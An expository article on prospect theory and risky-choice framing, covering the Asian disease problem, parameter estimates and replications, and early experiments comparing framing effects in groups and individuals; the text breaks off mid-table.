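# Prospect theory and framing effects in organisational decisions: what experiments show about group choice

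## Reference points, loss aversion and framing

Prospect theory is a model of how people choose between options when the outcome is uncertain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992. In the model, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, the outcome they treat as neutral, rather than by the total wealth or welfare it would leave them with. Describing the same options differently can shift that reference point, which may change their choice.

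Most of the evidence comes from individuals who answer questions alone, but boards, committees and project teams make many of the important decisions in organisations. Since the 1980s, experimenters have tested whether changing the description of a problem affects groups more or less than individuals. They use the problems and vocabulary of the individual theory, and usually its explanations.

### Expected utility

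The older model, expected utility theory, goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. In this model, a person assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. People are cautious because extra money is worth less to them the more they have. If a second $100 is worth less to someone than the first, they will prefer a sure $100 to an even chance of $200 or nothing. Tversky and Kahneman note in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that the theory grew out of the analysis of games of chance and began as a "normative model of an idealized decision maker". For several decades economists also used it to describe how real people behave.

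Expected utility theory implies that if two options pay the same amount in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, tested this on 156 money managers at a workshop, using imagined prizes that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, one option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index fell or gained less than 30 points, nothing if it gained 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it gained more than 35. Sixty-eight per cent chose the certain $25,000. The second problem replaced the $25,000 that both options paid in the below-30 case with nothing, and 77% chose the option with a chance at $75,000. Just over half the managers (53%) made this pair of choices, which no assignment of utilities can produce. Departures from expected utility are therefore not confined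 to students. A similar test on 98 Stanford students gave much the same pattern.

### Editing and evaluation

The 1979 theory divides a choice into two phases. In the editing phase, a person simplifies the problem by coding each outcome as a gain or a loss, merging identical outcomes, dropping what the options share, and discarding any option that is plainly worse than another. In the evaluation phase, the person attaches a value to each coded outcome and a decision weight to each probability, then picks the option with the highest weighted sum.

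A question in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) shows how much the editing matters. They gave 150 students two decisions at once. In the first, 84% chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, the two popular choices amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular ones amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether one wins or loses. When the experimenters showed the combined totals to 86 other people, all of them chose the better pair. The students had valued each decision separately, from its own reference point. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people treat many simultaneous decisions outside the laboratory in the same way.

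The editing phase, which Tversky and Kahneman had renamed the framing phase by 1992, is also the least precisely specified part of the theory. They conceded that year that "no formal theory of framing is available". The theory's calculations are exact once someone has set the reference point, but they don't determine that point. In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the frame a person adopts depends partly on the wording and partly on the person's norms, habits and character.

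Prospect theory uses two functions to describe how people evaluate options. The value function turns gains and losses into subjective value. It flattens with distance from the reference point, so the step from a $10 gain to a $20 gain feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120, and the same holds for losses. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, which is called loss aversion and is measured by the coefficient λ (lambda). The weighting function turns stated probabilities into decision weights. People overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones, so a rise from 90% to certainty counts for more than a rise from 30% to 40%.

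### The 1992 formulas

The original version of prospect theory transformed each probability separately. As a result, the formula could assign a higher value to an option that was worse in every respect, and it did not extend well to gambles with many outcomes. The 1992 revision, cumulative prospect theory, transforms cumulative probabilities instead. The weight on a gain is the transformed probability of doing at least that well minus the transformed probability of doing better.

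For the value function Tversky and Kahneman used a power curve:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

and for the weighting functions, one for gains and one for losses:

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

w⁻(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

They estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, each of whom was paid a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble beside a descending list of seven sure amounts, and the student indicated whether they preferred the gamble or each sure amount. A second, finer list then narrowed down the amount at which the student switched. The median exponents α and β were both 0.88, the median λ was 2.25, and the weighting parameters were γ = 0.61 for gains and δ = 0.69 for losses.

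With those numbers, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.13, and a 95% chance gets about 0.79. The cumulative rule gives the extra weight to the best outcome. For example, suppose a player rolls a die and wins $2, $4 or $6 on the even faces and pays on the odd ones. Each winning face has a probability of 0.167, but the $6 prize gets a weight of about 0.24, the $4 prize about 0.10 and the $2 prize about 0.08.

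The evidence for λ came from separate questions that mixed gains with losses. The median student would accept a 50% chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of at least $202. For a possible loss of $25, the required gain was $61.

Tversky and Kahneman used a pair of questions to isolate the role of the reference point. They first asked students to consider an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, and to say what prize would make up for increasing the possible loss to $50. The median answer was $112, so a $30 larger loss required a $62 larger prize. They then added $70 to every amount, which changed the problem only by turning all the outcomes into gains. The worst outcome again fell by $30, from $50 to $20, but a $29 increase in the best outcome was now enough to compensate.

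### The disease problem and description invariance

Rational choice theory assumes that rewording equivalent options should not change a choice, a principle called description invariance. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, call it one of the least controversial principles behind the theory, which is why psychologists take violations of it so seriously.

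The best-known test is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, from the 1981 paper. Respondents imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual Asian disease "expected to kill 600 people". Officials have two programmes to choose from, and respondents are told to assume that the scientific estimates of their consequences are exact. Some respondents see the programmes in a gain frame and others in a loss frame.

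| | Sure option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | "200 people will be saved" | "1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved", against a "2/3 probability that no people will be saved" |
| Loss frame | "400 people will die" | "1/3 probability that nobody will die", against a "2/3 probability that 600 people will die" |

Each column describes a single programme, because if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. In the original experiment, 28% of participants chose the risky option in the gain frame and 78% chose it in the loss frame. The framing effect is the difference between these shares, here 50 percentage points.

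This breaks description invariance only if the two rows mean the same thing to the people who read them. A reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, which would make the sure option better in the first row than in the second. Mandel and Kapler therefore used the word "exactly" in their version, which concerned a $600 investment.

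### Working the problem through

The gain frame sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so every life saved is a gain, while the loss frame sets it at no deaths, so every death is a loss. Each risky option has only one outcome that differs from zero, so the option's value is the value of that outcome multiplied by its decision weight. With the 1992 median estimates, the weight is 0.336 for a one-third chance of a gain and 0.564 for a two-thirds chance of a loss.

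| | Sure option | Risky option | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain frame | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 0.336 × 600^0.88 ≈ 94 | Sure |
| Loss frame | −λ × 400^0.88 ≈ −195λ | −λ × 0.564 × 600^0.88 ≈ −157λ | Risky |

The preference reverses, as it did among the respondents. But λ multiplies both entries in the bottom row. With λ at 2.25, the two options are worth about −439 and −353. With λ at 1, meaning no loss aversion, they are worth −195 and −157, so the risky option still has the higher value. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that the coefficient cancels whenever every outcome is a loss, so only gambles that mix gains and losses can reveal it. The reversal comes from the curvature of the value function and from the decision weights. A framing effect of this kind is therefore not evidence of loss aversion, although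 writers on management often present it as such. Likewise, an experiment in which groups show a larger or smaller framing effect of this kind than individuals does not show whether groups are more or less loss averse.

Curvature and weighting do different amounts of work in the two frames. Divide each row by the value of 600 lives, and the sure gain is worth 0.380 of the full prize while the gamble is worth 0.336. Since 0.336 is almost exactly one third, the weighting function has hardly touched the probability, and curvature alone makes the sure option better. In the loss frame the sure loss is worth 0.700 of the full loss and the gamble 0.564. An unweighted probability would have put the gamble at 0.667, so most of its advantage comes from people underweighting a two-thirds chance. (In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman credited curvature and weighting in both frames. Their later estimates support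 that for losses but not for gains.)

With the 1992 medians, the same comparison implies that the preference reverses between frames only when the chance of saving everyone is between roughly a quarter and three quarters. If that chance were only 5% and the sure option saved 30 people, the formulas predict that people would choose the gamble in both frames, because they overweight the small chance of a complete rescue and underweight the 95% chance of disaster. If the chance were 95% and the sure option saved 570, the formulas predict that people would choose the sure option in both frames.

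All of this assumes that people adopt the reference point the wording suggests. Someone might instead treat the sure option as the baseline and see the gamble as a one-third chance of 400 more survivors and a two-thirds chance of 200 fewer. That is a mixed gamble, so λ no longer cancels. The possible gain contributes about 65 and the possible loss about −60λ, so any λ above 1.1 or so makes the gamble unattractive. This person would choose the sure option under either description and show no framing effect. So if loss aversion affects choice in the disease problem, it discourages the risky option that the loss frame is known for encouraging.

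### Replications and later estimates

The 1979 paper used small samples, with at most 141 people answering any question. In *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. In the pooled data, the original results replicated for 94% of the questions. Kahneman and Tversky had based their argument on comparisons between pairs of questions, and 12 of 13 such comparisons also replicated. However, 77% of the country-level effects were smaller than the originals.

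The comparison that failed tested the reflection effect, the tendency of preferences to flip when gains become losses of the same size. That pair of questions showed the effect in only 16% of the countries, because people were close to indifferent in both versions. Two other pairs showed it in 63% and 84% of countries. The comparison that varied only the framing of a choice replicated in all 19. Overall, the replication gives good grounds for trusting the general pattern of the 1979 choices, but weaker grounds for assuming that people who avoid risk over gains will seek it over losses in any particular problem. The explanation of the disease problem depends on that assumption.

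The most comprehensive figure for λ comes from *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), which collected 607 estimates from 150 articles published or circulated between 1992 and 2017. The mean is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Individual estimates vary far more than this narrow interval for the mean might suggest. In the 2021 version, Brown and colleagues reported a median of 1.69, a long tail of high values, and 93.9% of estimates above 1.

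Other teams have found lower averages. Brown and colleagues cite an analysis of 109 estimates from consumer brand choice, which gave 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the model, and an analysis of mixed gambles, which gave 1.31. The mixed-gamble analysis had only 19 estimates, but its team fitted the same model to all the raw data, so some of the gap may reflect how researchers calculate λ rather than how people choose. Definitions of λ also differ, and the λ in the power formula changes with the unit of money if the exponents for gains and losses are unequal. Researchers also disagree about when loss aversion appears. Ert and Erev's *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* lists six experimental conditions that make it more likely, including high stakes. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records five studies by Zeif and Yechiam that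 found no loss aversion for small amounts.

Some people, especially in finance, still treat 2.25 as a constant for the loss-aversion coefficient λ, but they should not, because it is the median estimate from 25 students. Any of these values gives the same prediction for the disease problem, because λ cancels out.

Curvature and weighting do matter there, and the evidence on them has shifted somewhat. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. The averages correspond to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, which imply considerably more curvature than the 0.88 estimated in 1992. At those values, saving 200 lives is worth 48% as much as saving 600, and losing 400 is 75% as bad as losing 600, so the preference in the disease problem would reverse even if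 people took the probabilities at face value.

However, the averages hide variation between studies that a later version, *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025), describes as "vast". It finds that the measurement method predicts the result better than anything else coded. Lists of sure amounts, for example, yield exponents that imply less curvature than straight choices between two options do. The 1992 medians came from lists and the disease problem is a straight choice, so the worked calculation may understate the role of curvature. If the parameters depend on how an experimenter asks the question, applying estimates from students to managers is questionable even when a manager decides alone.

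### From one person to a committee

The formulas describe a person with one reference point, one value function and one pair of weighting functions, but a committee has several of each. Even in the 1992 sample, where every student faced the same gambles under the same instructions, Tversky and Kahneman found large differences between people. A student's answers to the same question in different sessions agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.55 across students. How cautious a student was about gains also did little to predict how cautious the same student would be about losses. So there is no typical member whose parameters could stand in for the group's.

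Even if every member's preferences were known, the outcome would still depend on the decision rule, which determines how those preferences lead to a group choice. Suppose four members of a five-person committee favour the sure option in the gain frame, and two of those four switch to the risky option in the loss frame. The fifth member favours the risky option in both frames. Under majority rule, the committee switches from the sure option to the risky one, although three of its five members never changed their minds. If the risky option needs unanimous support and the sure option is the default, the committee picks the sure option in both frames and shows no framing effect. If the chair decides, the committee's choice changes only if the chair is one of the two members who switched.

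Members also talk before they decide, and discussion can change the preferences that the decision rule then combines. It may push a group further in the direction most of its members already leaned. It may also remove the effect of the frame. In the disease problem, only one member has to subtract 200 from 600 and mention the 400 deaths for the whole committee to have both descriptions.

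## The disease problem put to individuals

Researchers need to know how strongly a frame affects individuals before they can tell whether it affects a committee more than it would affect the members alone. The usual benchmark is the 1981 result, a framing effect of 50 percentage points. Most later studies have found an effect about half that size. An experimenter who compared today's committees with the 1981 students could therefore wrongly conclude that deciding as a group weakens the effect.

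### From the classroom to online panels

Tversky and Kahneman gave the disease problem to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia in a short classroom questionnaire; 152 read the gain frame and 155 the loss frame. Each student saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half would have chosen differently had they received the other version. Tversky and Kahneman reported the same reversal among university faculty and physicians but gave no figures.

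Later samples are larger and more varied. Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (*Online panels in social science research*, 2019) recruited people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and Prime Panels, which pools market-research panels. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (*Tapped out or barely tapped*, 2019) compared established Mechanical Turk workers with newcomers who had completed fewer than 50 tasks. Shimizu and Udagawa (*A re-examination of the effect of contextual group size*, 2011) put the problem to the Japanese public, first in face-to-face interviews, then in a web survey. Kühberger (*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, 2023) gives the average from a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that used similar problems.

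| Sample | Chose risky option, gain frame (%) | Chose risky option, loss frame (%) | Framing effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 (Tversky and Kahneman) | 28 | 78 | 50 |
| 1999 meta-analysis (Kühberger) | 37 | 59 | 22 |
| 446 Mechanical Turk workers (Chandler and colleagues) | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.7 |
| 534 Prime Panels members (Chandler and colleagues) | 36.3 | 62.9 | 26.6 |
| Established workers, first study (Robinson and colleagues) | 22.8 | 51.9 | 29.1 |
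| Newcomers, first study (Robinson and colleagues) | 39.1 | 70.5 | 31.4 |
| Established workers, second study (Robinson and colleagues) | 23.7 | 56.0 | 32.3 |
| Newcomers, second study (Robinson and colleagues) | 36.0 | 72.4 | 36.4 |
| 329 Japanese interviewees (Shimizu and Udagawa) | 31.2 | 45.5 | 14.3 |
| 310 Japanese web respondents (Shimizu and Udagawa) | 29.6 | 46.8 | 17.2 |

The Prime Panels row leaves out 248 people who failed a simple vocabulary check. The framing effect among them was 22.5 points, so careless reading shrinks it a little but doesn't produce it.

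The largest collections of results use Cohen's d, a standardised measure of effect size. The 1981 result has a d of about 1.2, while the Many Labs project found 0.60 when it ran the problem on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Kühberger translates 0.60 into a shift of 28 percentage points, from 36% to 64%. The Many Labs figure deserves particular weight because the project pooled every sample it collected, so selective publication cannot have inflated it.

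In spring 2020 the problem stopped being hypothetical. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries, who imagined the disease threatening their own country. The effect was 0.69, or about 30 points around an even split. People who reported more stress or more worry about the virus showed slightly larger effects. The pandemic may well have strengthened the effect, but the evidence for that is indirect: the respondents were volunteers from social media, nearly three quarters of them women, and among men the effect was no larger than in Many Labs. (Kühberger cites another estimate, from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, as further support. It comes from the same survey, so it isn't an independent replication.)

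About 7,000 of the respondents recognised the problem, and they showed a smaller effect. Chandler and colleagues found no such difference among Mechanical Turk workers, a quarter of whom had seen the problem before. Familiarity is still worth checking in experiments on managers, since many will have read about the problem in a popular book or come across it on a course.

### Reversal or shift

In the 1981 study, the majority choice differed between the two frames. In many later studies, the frame changed how many people chose each option but not which option most people chose. In both Japanese samples, most people chose the sure option whichever version they read. Robinson and colleagues' two groups of workers showed framing effects of nearly the same size, but newcomers took more risks in both frames, so a clear majority of them chose the risky option in the loss frame. The established workers'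 52% and 56% were statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

Kühberger uses an invented example to show that the same data can support prospect theory on one test and contradict it on another. Suppose that 10 of 30 people choose the sure option in the gain frame and 3 of 30 choose it in the loss frame. The difference between the frames is statistically significant, so there is a framing effect. But most people gamble in both frames, whereas prospect theory, as researchers usually state it, predicts that most will choose the sure option in the gain frame.

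Kühberger objects that the theory has no account of error. Taken literally, it predicts that everyone will choose the sure gain and the risky loss, but about a quarter of the 1981 students did not. One answer is that people differ in their value functions and decision weights, as Tversky and Kahneman's own estimates showed. Choices in such a population would shift between frames, but the majority preference would not necessarily reverse. This answer reconciles the theory with the results, but it makes a shift alone weak evidence for the theory, because nearly every rival explanation also predicts one.

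The difference between the frames is the safer measure for comparisons with groups, but the level of support in each frame also needs reporting, because a committee that votes by majority makes the same decision whether 52% or 70% of its members support an option.

### What changes the size of the effect

Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, covered about 30,000 participants and estimated the average effect of framing on risky decisions at 0.31. A 2018 update, which corrected for publication bias, estimated it at 0.52. The estimate ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the design, but no variation eliminated the effect. A 2022 project by DeKay and colleagues, also described in the review, simultaneously varied what was at stake (lives, money, animals or crops), the size of the stakes, the probabilities (thirteen in all), and the order and layout of the options. The effect averaged about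 26 points and persisted across almost all of these variations.

The size of the framing effect seems to depend on probability. In *Probabilities and the risky-choice framing effect*, DeKay and Garge (2023) report that the effect is largest at middling probabilities and smaller towards either extreme. This pattern fits the 1992 formulas, but Kühberger's 1999 meta-analysis only partly supported their predictions for low probabilities.

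In a 2002 experiment, Kühberger and two colleagues found the usual framing effect with both real and imagined payoffs, but only when the sums were large enough. With small sums, people gambled under either framing.

Personal characteristics predict little about how susceptible someone is to framing. Time pressure tends to enlarge the effect and enforced deliberation tends to reduce it, so researchers expected reflective people to resist it. Kühberger finds no consistent relationship with thinking style and only a slight one with numeracy. *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025) also reports bias in people who score well on both. A board can't assume that recruiting analytical directors deals with framing.

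These findings do not apply to every kind of framing. Goal framing is a different technique, which emphasises what people lose by not acting rather than what they gain by acting. Kühberger finds that its effects are very small and mostly not significant, with early meta-analyses putting them at around 0.10. The disease problem does not support the common advice that a warning about losses persuades better than a promise of gains.

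### Six lives or six thousand

In the 1990s the psychologist X. T. Wang and colleagues changed the number of people at risk and kept the probabilities the same. They called this number the group size, though it refers to the people who might die, not the people deciding. The usual framing effect appeared with 6,000 or 600 lives at stake. With 60 or 6, the effect disappeared, and most people chose the risky option in both frames.

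Shimizu and Udagawa suspected this might be limited to students in laboratories, and repeated the test in their two Japanese samples. Each cell below shows the percentage choosing the risky option in the gain frame, then in the loss frame, with the framing effect in brackets.

| Lives at stake | Wang and Johnston, 1995 | Japanese interviews | Japanese web survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 40.9, 61.4 (20.5) | not tested | 24.8, 43.1 (18.3) |
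| 600 | 40.0, 68.0 (28.0) | 31.2, 45.5 (14.3) | 29.6, 46.8 (17.2) |
| 60 | 67.5, 65.0 (−2.5) | 32.6, 58.4 (25.8) | 34.3, 47.5 (13.2) |
| 6 | 64.0, 70.0 (6.0) | 43.4, 54.0 (10.6) | 43.6, 63.8 (20.2) |

Like Wang's respondents, the Japanese respondents took more risks when fewer lives were at stake. But the framing effect did not disappear as it had in Wang's study, and neither sample showed a reliable tendency for it to shrink. The effect was in doubt only in the interviews with six lives, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

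Wang proposed that people think of six victims as a family and sixty as a familiar community, so loyalty decides their choice, and the wording matters only when the victims are an anonymous crowd. Shimizu and Udagawa suggest that such numbers may mean more to students than to the general public. The results may also differ by chance. Wang and Johnston had 40 to 50 people per cell, so their 6-point effect for six lives is compatible with anything from about −12 to 24 points, a range that includes both Japanese results. The Japanese data are also limited because nearly a third of the interviewees gave no usable answer. On balance, the claim that framing effects vanish for small numbers seems unreliable.

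The half of the result that did replicate fits poorly with prospect theory. Under the theory's 1992 power function, dividing every outcome by 100 divides the value of both options by the same factor, so anyone who prefers the sure option with 600 lives at stake should also prefer it with six. In practice, people's preferences changed with the number of lives.

### Why the wording matters

Prospect theory explains the effect by a change of reference point. Its main rivals start from the wording of the problem, which gives both possible outcomes of the risky option, everyone saved or no one saved, but only part of the outcome of the sure option. It states that 200 people will be saved and doesn't mention the other 400.

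One rival explanation is that people take the sure option to mean "at least 200" saved or "at least 400" dead. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, attribute this explanation to the psychologist David Mandel and doubt that it explains much. The effect also appears with monetary gambles, and no one offered a sure $500 thinks they might get more.

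McKenzie and Sher's own theory is that the choice of frame carries information. People tend to call a glass half empty if it was full before, so the phrase tells the listener about the past even though "half full" describes the same glass. One of their examples is a 1989 experiment in which people playing research supervisors gave a bigger budget to a team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie later asked people to describe a strong or a weak team to a manager, and those with the strong team were more likely to give the number of successes, so a manager who responds to the frame is using real information about the team.

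This explanation works well when a report describes a single thing, such as a team, a treatment or a supplier. It works less well for the disease problem, where both programmes are described in the same frame. A speaker who talks of lives saved may be optimistic, but McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet established why that should favour the sure programme over the risky one.

Fuzzy-trace theory, from the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, holds that people reduce numbers to their simplest meaning, or gist. In the gain frame, the choice becomes "some people are saved" against "some are saved or no one is", and the first sounds better. In the loss frame, it becomes "some people die" against "some die or no one does", and the second sounds better. The theory explains both choices by the contrast between some and none, without a value function, so removing the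 "none" from the risky option should remove the effect.

Experimenters can test these accounts by completing the descriptions. If the sure option reads "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", the numbers add up to 600, so readers can't take "200" to mean "at least 200". Prospect theory implies that this addition should make little difference as long as people keep the same reference point. It also implies that deleting the chance that no one is saved should change nothing, since an outcome of zero adds no value, as *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) notes. Kühberger found in 1995 that completing the sure option eliminated the framing effect, and his review reports that deleting parts of the risky option can do the same. Other combinations enlarge or reverse the effect.

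(A similar result by the political scientist James Druckman is less telling. His sure option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", which mixes the two frames. With no single reference point on offer, prospect theory need not predict an effect.)

For some years the completed versions looked like strong evidence that lopsided wording produced the effect. DeKay and Dou (2024) then tested this idea systematically in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*. They scored a description +1 if it gave only the good half of an option, −1 if it gave only the bad half, and 0 if it gave both. If the idea is right, people should favour the risky option more as the difference between its score and the sure option's score rises. That difference is 0 − 1 = −1 in the classic gain frame and 0 − (−1) = +1 in the classic loss frame,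 which yields the usual effect. With complete descriptions it is zero in both frames, so the effect should vanish.

DeKay and Dou wrote nine pairs of descriptions for each frame and gave each participant one pair, in four scenarios: a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The scores predicted choices very well among 906 people online and 521 students. But when both options had complete descriptions, a framing effect about half the standard size remained. Only 97 people had seen those versions, so DeKay repeated the experiment in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026). The effect remained in this new sample of 1,697 people, which matched the US census and included 477 people who saw complete descriptions.

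None of these explanations fits all the results. The "at least" reading can explain at most the half of the effect that complete descriptions remove. Fuzzy-trace theory accounts for the differences between versions but does not predict the half that remains. Prospect theory allows for that remainder but not for the large changes caused by adding or deleting a phrase. DeKay reports that a rescaled version of the scoring model fits all three samples, but this fit does not explain why "saved" and "die" should still lead to different choices when all the numbers are given. The standard effect most plausibly has at least two causes of roughly equal size. If so, a committee member who points out the missing 400 deaths would weaken the effect but probably not eliminate it.

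### Whether it is an error

If prospect theory is right, the framing effect is an error, because people choose differently between outcomes they would recognise as the same. Reyna and colleagues also call it irrational, although they trace it to gist. On the "at least" reading, the effect is not an error, because the two versions mean different things to the reader. It is also not an error if the frame is an honest hint. In an experiment the frame carries no information, because chance decides which version each participant sees, but participants have no way of knowing that.

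McKenzie and colleagues add a defence that doesn't depend on how people read the sentences. Rewording should leave a choice unchanged only if the person has a definite preference, and many people may have none between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving 600. Having no settled preference differs from being indifferent, because an indifferent person would switch for one extra life, while a person with no settled preference might not switch for ten. If neither option is better by the person's own values, choosing one in the first frame and the other in the second breaks no rule.

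That is a reasonable defence of a single choice but less convincing for a series of them. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair of simultaneous gambles, 73% of students picked a combination that left them $10 worse off than another available combination, whether they won or lost. A gap in their preferences can't justify that choice unless they didn't prefer more money to less. Organisations make many choices at once, often based on papers from different departments, so they are exposed to this kind of loss.

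Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people who see their conflicting answers are typically puzzled and wish to be consistent, but they offered no figures. In 1993 Deborah Frisch asked people who had shown the effect whether the two versions deserved the same answer. In one experiment 69% said yes, but in another only 47% did. McKenzie and colleagues showed people both versions in turn. In the gain frame 71% chose the sure option, compared with 55% in the loss frame, and about a fifth of participants switched with the frame. Those who switched rated answering differently at 1.3 on a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), while the others rated it at 0.1. Hearing arguments on both sides hardly changed either group's ratings. These results cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question, and people may have been defending the choices they had just made. Still,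 the results are evidence against the claim that everyone who shows the effect regrets it.

Decision makers in organisations also have to consider how others will judge their choices. *Observers Penalize Decision Makers Whose Risk Preferences Are Unaffected by Loss-Gain Framing* reports three experiments with 1,954 people, in which observers penalised decision makers who took the cautious option when the outcomes were described as losses. A manager who recognises the framing effect may therefore still find it prudent to make the choice that the framing encourages.

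## The first experiments on framed groups, 1986 to 1993

The first researchers to give framed problems to groups were trying to settle an older question about how discussion affects risk-taking. In 1961, business students chose greater risks after a group discussion than they had chosen alone. Psychologists soon found the same "risky shift" in many other samples, but they also found groups that shifted towards caution. *Decision Making in Individual and Team Contexts* (Major, 1992) reviews two theories that allow for both shifts. According to group polarisation theory, discussion strengthens whatever position most members already favour. According to group attenuation theory, discussion introduces other ways of seeing the problem, which weakens the influence of the problem's wording.

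The theories make opposite predictions about framing. Suppose most people lean towards the sure option in the gain frame and the risky option in the loss frame. If discussion strengthens those leanings, groups in the two frames will move further apart and show a larger framing effect than individuals do, which is called amplification. If discussion weakens the influence of the wording, the effect will be smaller in groups, which is called attenuation.

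The early research couldn't show which of these predictions was right. Nearly all of it used one questionnaire of 12 dilemmas, and Max Bazerman, a management researcher, objected in 1984 that every dilemma presented its outcomes as gains. Hartnett and Barber had tried a loss-framed version in 1974 and found that groups took even more risk than individuals. But groups had often shifted towards risk on the original version too, so this didn't show that the gap between the frames was wider for groups than for individuals.

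### A smaller effect and a larger one

Neale, Bazerman, Northcraft and Alperson (1986) gave people several problems adapted from Kahneman and Tversky, including a version of the disease problem. Participants first answered alone, then met in groups and had to agree on answers to the same problems in the same frame. *From individual preference construction to group decisions* (Milch, Weber and colleagues, 2009) reports that the individuals showed the usual framing effect and the groups a smaller one. Major adds that the groups took more risk than individuals in the gain frame and less in the loss frame. Attenuation theory predicts this pattern, but neither source gives the size of the change.

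Discussion may not fully explain why the groups showed a smaller framing effect. Every member had already worked through each problem once before the groups met, and people who have to deliberate tend to be less affected by framing even when they decide alone. To isolate the group's effect, an experimenter would also need people who answer twice on their own.

McGuire, Kiesler and Siegel (1987) got a different result with a budgeting task. The task had four scenarios, two framed as gains and two as losses, and each offered a choice between two investments. Participants again recorded a private preference before trying to reach a consensus. Some groups met face to face, and others discussed the scenarios by computer. The face-to-face groups showed the framing effect that prospect theory predicts, but the computer groups showed none.

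Reviewers disagree about whether this counts as amplification. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) classify it that way in *Bias in Judgment*, a review of experiments that compare individuals with groups on 15 biases. Major argues that the experiment can't answer the question because the private choices didn't consistently show a framing effect.

Much of this disagreement is about what amplification means. Kerr and colleagues define relative bias as the size of the bias in groups minus its size in individuals. If individuals show little or no framing effect and groups show a clear one, the difference is positive and the result counts as amplification. But people usually take amplification to mean that discussion exaggerates a bias the members already had. The experiment is poor evidence for that claim, since the members didn't reliably have the bias before the discussion.

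It isn't clear why the private choices were so irregular. McGuire and colleagues suggested that some participants had misunderstood the task. Major suspects that the frames contaminated each other. Everyone saw both gain and loss scenarios, and experiments on individuals had found that a first frame can still influence people after they read a second one. Either problem would make the private choices a bad baseline for judging the groups.

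In both kinds of meeting, the best predictor of a group's decision was the first position anyone proposed. The most influential member may tend to speak first, or the others may adopt the first position they hear, but McGuire and colleagues could not confirm either explanation. The first proposal could also predict the decision without influencing it, because if most members already prefer the risky option, the first proposal will probably be risky too.

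Following the first speaker would not by itself amplify a framing effect. If a random member spoke first and the group always agreed, groups would choose the risky option as often as individuals do, so the framing effect would be the same size.

### Changing the frame between the private choice and the meeting

Paese, Bieser and Tubbs (1993), in *Framing Effects and Choice Shifts in Group Decision Making*, separated the effect of the frame a group reads from the effect of the preferences its members have already formed. Either could explain a group's choice when the group reads the same frame its members read earlier. Participants answered alone in one frame and then joined groups of three. Half the groups read the same frame again, and the other half read the opposite one. Because everyone in a group had started with the same frame, the study did not test groups whose members had first read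 different frames.

Stoner (2007), in *The Effects of Framing on Decision Making*, a thesis on older adults' medical choices, describes the experiment. It used four scenarios: the disease problem, a financial decision at an imaginary company, a choice about heart surgery and a gamble for money. Each scenario had nine choices. The sure option stayed the same, while the risky option's chance of success rose from 10% in the first choice to 90% in the last. The answers therefore indicate how good the odds had to be before a person or group would take the risk, which a single choice can't show.

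Individuals showed a framing effect across the four scenarios. The groups' results, as Stoner reports them, depended on the scenario:

| Scenario | Groups compared with individuals | Difference between frames among groups |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | More cautious | More cautious in the gain frame |
| Company finances | No general shift reported | More cautious in the gain frame, with a weaker effect after a change of frame |
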